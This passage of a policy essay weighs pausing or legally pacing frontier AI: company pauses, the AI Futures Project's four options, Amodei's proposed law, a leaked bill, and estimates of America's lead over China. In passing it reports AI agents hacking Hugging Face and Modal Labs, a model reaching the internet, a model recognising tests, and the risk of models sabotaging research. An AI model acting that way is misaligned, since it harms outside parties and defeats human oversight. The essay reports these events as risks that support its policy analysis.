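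Automation could make a company fall much further behind for each month it pauses. Rodriguez reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If a rival automates all of its research, it could make several months of progress while the company pauses for one. If this lowered the optimist's chance of a good outcome after a failed pause from 87% to 80%, the chance of rivals joining would have to be at least 67%, instead of 38%, to justify the pause. This favours trying Irving's plan soon, while a failed pause would still do little harm. Alexander can answer that the same acceleration makes a lead at the end more valuable, but it would also make it harder for the leading companies to agree on the pause that Plan C requires.

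The effect on governments is even less certain. Lifland wants an immediate pause, partly to show China that America is serious. He would resume development, as slowly as possible, only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. OpenAI's pauses didn't persuade Trump to accept a slowdown, but this is weak evidence because the company presented them as security work. A company that stopped because it believed nobody could build the next generation safely would be making a much more alarming claim.

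Public warnings have had some effect on the companies. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, after resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Mowshowitz thinks people who quit and raise the alarm obviously help. He thinks Alexander mistakes the effect of everyone leaving for the effect of one more person leaving. One resignation can attract attention without destroying a company's safety team, though a hundred might also destroy the team.

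Irving's plan avoids most of these departures by giving people other work, though some researchers who want to build more capable models would still leave for rivals. A pause might also attract people, since Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice. In Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes asking these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice.

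Revenue would hold up at first, because customers could keep using the existing models. In its filing for the stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Its shares still rose about 7% on the day the six-week delay made headlines, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Investors evidently didn't regard six weeks as a disaster, but they might react very differently to a pause with no date for the next model, once customers began leaving for competitors' better models.

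### Knowing when to resume

OpenAI could judge relatively easily whether it had met its condition for resuming, because its engineers could attack their own defences and count the weaknesses they found. Even so, a model reached the internet about a month after the company restarted reinforcement learning in August with stronger safeguards. Judging whether alignment is good enough would be much harder with a model like Astra, which often recognises when it is being tested.

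Outsiders know still less, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training run it delayed, as Tech Trenches points out, and Anthropic alone decides when its security has improved enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan interviewed, welcomed the summer's pauses but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

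Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports that OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to pace frontier development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model is one that hasn't yet gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. If companies published honest figures, a steady fall would show that a rival was still training better base models. But these figures wouldn't detect a pause like the one in August, which stopped reinforcement learning. Before stopping, a company that tried Irving's plan would therefore need to decide which kinds of training its rivals had to give up, who would check, and on what date it would resume if they hadn't complied.

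## Slowing down by law in one country

Under a national law, each American developer could be much surer that its rivals had paused too, because the law would bind them all on the same day and could require all of them to admit inspectors. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies took a step toward such a law by publishing *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

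A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development* quotes the signers' warning of a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

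The signers wanted a way to slow AI development but named no speed, no measure of speed and no event that should trigger a slowdown. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company but said it would be needed "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz thought the groundwork had to start immediately, because governments that wait will have to use much worse methods or won't be able to coordinate at all. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI and its main rivals were saying that AI development should already be slower.

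The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* calls "pacing" vague enough to cover many policies. That vagueness probably helped the letter attract signatures, but lawmakers have to be specific. The Institute for Progress suggests a conditional version, in which the government decides in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications.

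### Four limits on American companies

The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, published more detailed proposals on 5 August after less than a week's work. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability appears in a country or in the world. Plan A begins with a deal between the United States and China, but here they suggest that the United States could regulate its own companies first and extend the rules abroad later. They describe four options and would introduce them roughly in order of difficulty, choosing between the second and third.

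The simplest option is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that only a company's own staff can use. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run finished models for customers. An auditor can check this fairly easily, but it would leave alignment researchers with no computing power for experiments. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

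A pause also has to cover research as a whole. Lifland later estimated the effect of Anthropic's decision to put off one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued. In his group's model, the decision delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

Option 2 divides up each company's computing power. At least 70%, say, would have to serve outside customers and at least 25% would have to go to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so a company that used it for capability research would be giving its discoveries to its competitors. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to decide which experiments count as safety research. The company would also be giving its discoveries to China, which is a drawback if the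 rule applies only in America.

Larsen and Dean estimated that a looser cap of 15% would gain about a year. But a fixed share becomes less strict as companies buy more chips. If total computing power quadruples each year, as Gan assumes, 5% of it will equal 20% of today's total after one year and 80% after two. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure how capable the models are and adjust the shares. They suggest combining many tests into a single score and keeping some private so that companies can't train their models to pass them.

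Option 3 limits how much AI can speed up AI research. Companies would have to wait some time, perhaps nine months, after a model finished training before using it for this research. The wait would also postpone when a model could sabotage research or shape the next model to serve its own aims.

Lifland estimates that a shorter wait, of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027, would delay AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The delay is longer than the wait, presumably because each generation of models is held back before it can be used to help build the next. If the ratio is similar for longer waits, a nine-month wait would gain somewhat more than a year. But auditors would have to recognise forbidden uses, and an engineer who asks the newest model to fix software might be improving either a customer's product or the next training run.

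Under the fourth option, independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal in principle because it limits what people care about. A company could keep improving its models if it had strong evidence that this was safe. Companies would also have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that needed ten times as much computing power.

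One per cent a month still adds up to about 11% over a year and 45% over five years, so the limit would have to fall quickly or apply only briefly. The estimates would also depend on who made them. An assessor who shared Christiano's view of the danger might forbid work that one who agreed with Dalrymple would approve. The August proposals acknowledge that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse such subjective judgments. By December, Lifland's group was arguing that safety assessments were, for now, the wrong basis for pacing and that limits on computing power were more promising.

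A slowdown that could survive a lawsuit probably needs a new act of Congress. Lifland and colleagues write that the government could make companies slow down today with almost no preparation, which may be true of the technology, but the legal position is much less clear. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that no existing law mentions training runs, capability limits or how companies divide up their computing power. The president would probably have to rely on emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act, and nobody has ever used either to slow down a technology. The Supreme Court has also ruled, six to three, that the emergency powers don't cover peacetime tariffs.

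### What Amodei wants Congress to pass

Amodei has become the most prominent advocate of such an act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Only the first was a promise Anthropic could keep by itself. The second would need an exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss their pace, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). For the third, Amodei suggested an international speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compared this limit to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and thought it was only just possible.

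In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation. He wants a law that covers only frontier companies and has five elements:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a new frontier model when they begin training it and when their staff begin using it, as well as before its release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
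- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders working inside each company would check whether its safety practices were adequate and whether staff followed them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** The government could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

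The waiting period is meant to give people time to study a model before it influences its successor. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa su próximo modelo* notes that companies could still use the model for safety work during the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of most white-collar work by about four. That estimate assumes companies keep to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, and Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

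By Lifland's estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would gain less than half a year unless the agency extended it. Amodei had in mind an extra year or two in September, so most of that time would have to come from the pacing element, the least developed of the five. According to Diario TI, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but he leaves it to an agency to set them.

A limit on computing power slows harmless research along with dangerous research, but an auditor can measure it. A threshold avoids some of that harm to research by applying only when a model becomes dangerous, though someone then has to decide whether safety has improved enough to match, and may misjudge it. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputes over such decisions. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he trusts the companies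 even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

Amodei rejects a stop or a pause for three reasons: he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. The first is a reason against America stopping alone, but not against a pause that China joins and inspectors can verify. The benefits are a strong reason against a halt of several decades but a weak one against a pause of a year. His case against a short, verified pause that includes China therefore rests mainly on his confidence in safety. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains this confidence, and wants him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part.

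Mowshowitz also doubts that the other elements would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. A developer could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law and revealed little. Anthropic itself has one safety framework for California's AI law and another for its own use. Companies also haven't given outside evaluators quite the access they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets.

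According to Diario TI, Amodei wants a law because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger everyone. He compares AI to aviation and medicines, where safety rules are compulsory. A law would also remove one incentive to race, because if every American company had to slow down, none would lose customers to an American rival by doing so.

### The draft that leaked in October

Six weeks before Amodei's second essay, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill was weaker on three important points than what Amodei now recommends.

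| | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Evaluators who need no licence | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| When the government can block a model | When it shows a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent | When the risk to the public is unacceptable, under a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Federal law overrides some of them | States can go further in most areas |

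The rule for blocking models matters most. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. Most people would find that risk unacceptable, but a government lawyer would struggle to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. The October draft would leave the government almost powerless in Karnofsky's "grey zone", where nobody can show that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. The November version would let the government act there if officials were willing to make a contested judgment.

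Safety advocates also considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Frontier Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would create an official who could license outside assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Like the draft, it would let the government suspend a company's development only if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it would give that power to the commerce secretary.

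In a June discussion draft, its sponsors had proposed overriding, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that a federal law on frontier AI should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that a company that obeys it should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

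Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei's essay may mean that the company has changed its position, or that he is willing to ask for more in public than its lobbyists do in private. The next text Anthropic sends to Congress will be better evidence of the company's position.

### How small one country can make the risk

Amodei writes that "with the right choices" people can make the risks from AI very small. Global coordination is still one of his three steps, and he doesn't say that America could do this alone. But Lifland notices that the second essay relies little on global coordination, and infers that Amodei probably thinks a domestic slowdown would be enough. Lifland disagrees because he doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's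 help.

This is largely a disagreement about how fast safety research reduces the danger. The table starts from a 25% risk, Scott Alexander's figure for the overall chance of doom, and takes 1% as "very small".

| How quickly the risk falls | Time to get from 25% to 1% |
|---|---|
| By 10% a year | About 30 years |
| By half every year | 4.6 years |
| By half every 2.9 months | 13.5 months |

The fastest rate is Gan's central estimate for a company that puts all its computing power into safety research. If the company used only a quarter of its computing power, as Option 2 would require, and progress fell in proportion, the same reduction would take about four and a half years. Buying more chips would shorten that time. An American lead of 6 to 12 months is therefore nearly long enough on the most favourable assumptions and far too short on the others. Nobody has measured the rate, so a government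 that relied on a domestic slowdown alone wouldn't know whether its lead was long enough.

Mowshowitz objects to what he calls the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, which holds that careful work and moderate caution are enough. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, and that careless developers could make matters much worse. But if nobody has a method for aligning superintelligence, even the most careful company would still fail.

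A domestic slowdown could still be worthwhile. In the table's middle case, a single year cuts the risk from 25% to 12.5%, a large gain, though the remaining risk is far from "very small". A slowdown might also make an agreement easier to reach. Lifland hopes it would show China that Washington was serious, and it would let inspectors test their methods at home before two rival governments had to trust them.

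### Would China overtake?

The main objection to a slowdown in one country is that it lets others get ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's argument that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese developers who haven't slowed down will pass them. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

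The newsletter ChinaTalk examined this objection in December and found it weaker than it looks, because much of China's progress depends on America's. Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones by release date. The true gap may be about two months longer, since American companies often delay releasing their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

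ChinaTalk uses an estimate from the Institute for Progress of how far behind China would be without American help. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the leading Chinese ones. Based on how models have improved with computing power in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about six and a half months shorter, which the Institute attributes to distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

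ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides distilling American models, they can copy methods that have already worked, steal secrets and buy older training data for much less than it first cost. All of this helps them less if the leader slows down. Lifland and colleagues use the same point to argue for domestic rules, which they say would leave China with weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal.

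ChinaTalk considers two kinds of rule. Limits on inputs, such as computing power or the use of AI in research, would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so losing half its chips sets a company back only a little. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, each halving of that advantage shortens the lead by about three and a quarter months. American companies could then give up three quarters of their research computing power and still be six and a half months ahead of what Chinese companies could achieve on their own, though copying would reduce the visible lead.

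A very strict limit leaves much less room. If American companies now spend half their computing power on capability research, Option 2 would cut that share to 5%, a tenth as much. If Chinese companies changed nothing, the American advantage would fall from 16-fold to 1.6-fold, which is worth only about two months.

Under the other kind of rule, companies keep developing AI at the same speed but wait longer before releasing each model. If they wait an extra six months, Chinese developers also get their examples six months later. The gap between the two countries' public models then stays about the same, but the gap between their best models, released or not, may grow. As ChinaTalk recognises, though, this isn't pacing. It gives testers more time but doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. It also doesn't prevent attacks by unreleased models, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face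 had never been released.

### An example in which both countries slow down

Suppose a law halves the speed of American AI progress. China is 6.5 months behind. If it continued at its old speed, it would close the gap by half a month every month and draw level after 13 months. By then, American AI would be 6.5 months behind its original schedule, so the law would have gained 6.5 months for safety work.

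But Chinese companies can't copy models that don't exist yet. To pass the Americans, they would have to rely on their own efforts, and without copying they are 13 months behind. As they approach the American frontier, they have less left to learn from it, so they slow down and draw level only after 26 months. In that case, the law has gained 13 months. The next table compares these cases with two others.

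| Assumption about China | Months until it draws level | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its present speed, starting 6.5 months behind | 13 | 6.5 months |
| Relies on its own work, starting 13 months behind | 26 | 13 months |
| The same, but chip shortages cut its own speed by a quarter | 52 | 26 months |
| The same as the second case, but its own speed doubles | 9 | 4 months |

The 6.5 and 13 months in the first two rows don't depend on how sharply America slows down, because a milder slowdown lasts longer and gains the same total. If ChinaTalk is right, the "amount" in Amodei's warning is about twice what the visible lead suggests, and a delay of one year, but not several, is possible without an agreement.

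This result could reverse if some of its assumptions are wrong. Chinese companies may keep much of what they have learned from America, including algorithms that keep helping them after they catch up. They would then catch up in less than 26 months. They might also steal the weights of the best American models and use them to speed up their own research. The last row of the table shows how little time would be left if automated research doubled China's speed. The 13-month estimate also depends on the past relationship between computing power and capability continuing, and one important discovery could change that relationship.

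An average lag of seven months may overstate the American lead in software, which matters most for self-improvement because most AI research is software work. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the American frontier in programming by AI agents, and has copied most there. In the copying campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, the Chinese company MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of 16 million exchanges and focused on this kind of programming. American companies now hide their models' reasoning, but customers can still see the code a model writes and the steps it takes, and can check the code by running it.

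Other recent evidence suggests that China is falling further behind. America has tightened its rules on renting AI chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and one Chinese developer has reportedly postponed its releases. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, reports an estimate that the lag could reach nine months if defences against distillation hold. Anthropic says early evidence shows its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Blocking distillation would bring the visible lead closer to 13 months, but extending it beyond that would require a larger advantage in chips or research.

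### How large a lead is enough

Amodei wants to pair domestic rules with stricter controls on chip exports, because a longer lead would allow a longer slowdown. Qian doubts that America would use a longer lead to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead America had to be before it could slow down, nobody gave her a clear answer. Their policies implied that a bigger lead was always better. She argues that the fear of losing depends less on test results than on impressions, including impressions of Chinese strength in industries that have little to do with frontier AI. If so, policymakers might still not feel ready to slow down even if America doubled its lead.

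Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made a related argument in November 2025. It estimated that America had about ten times as much computing power as China, equivalent to a lead of one to two years, and argued that safety rules would have too small an effect on that lead to matter. This is convincing for testing and reporting requirements, but it doesn't settle the case for a slowdown, which is meant to use up a noticeable part of the lead.

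A law could deal with Qian's problem by fixing the amount of delay in advance. For example, Congress could allow a total delay of nine months and require companies to resume if independent tests showed that Chinese models were within two months of American ones. This would be a conditional commitment with an escape clause triggered by independent tests rather than a company's own opinion of its rivals. Beijing would also know how close Chinese models had to get to end the American slowdown.

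Polls suggest voters would support some kind of action. Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. In an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But people who say AI is moving too fast may be thinking more about jobs or schools than superintelligence, and may not accept a slowdown that also delays medical progress.

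Some politicians want to go much further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, and that Casar responded to the November essay by saying "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". But the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said in September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN. Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and unless he changes his mind, a law to slow AI down would probably need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.
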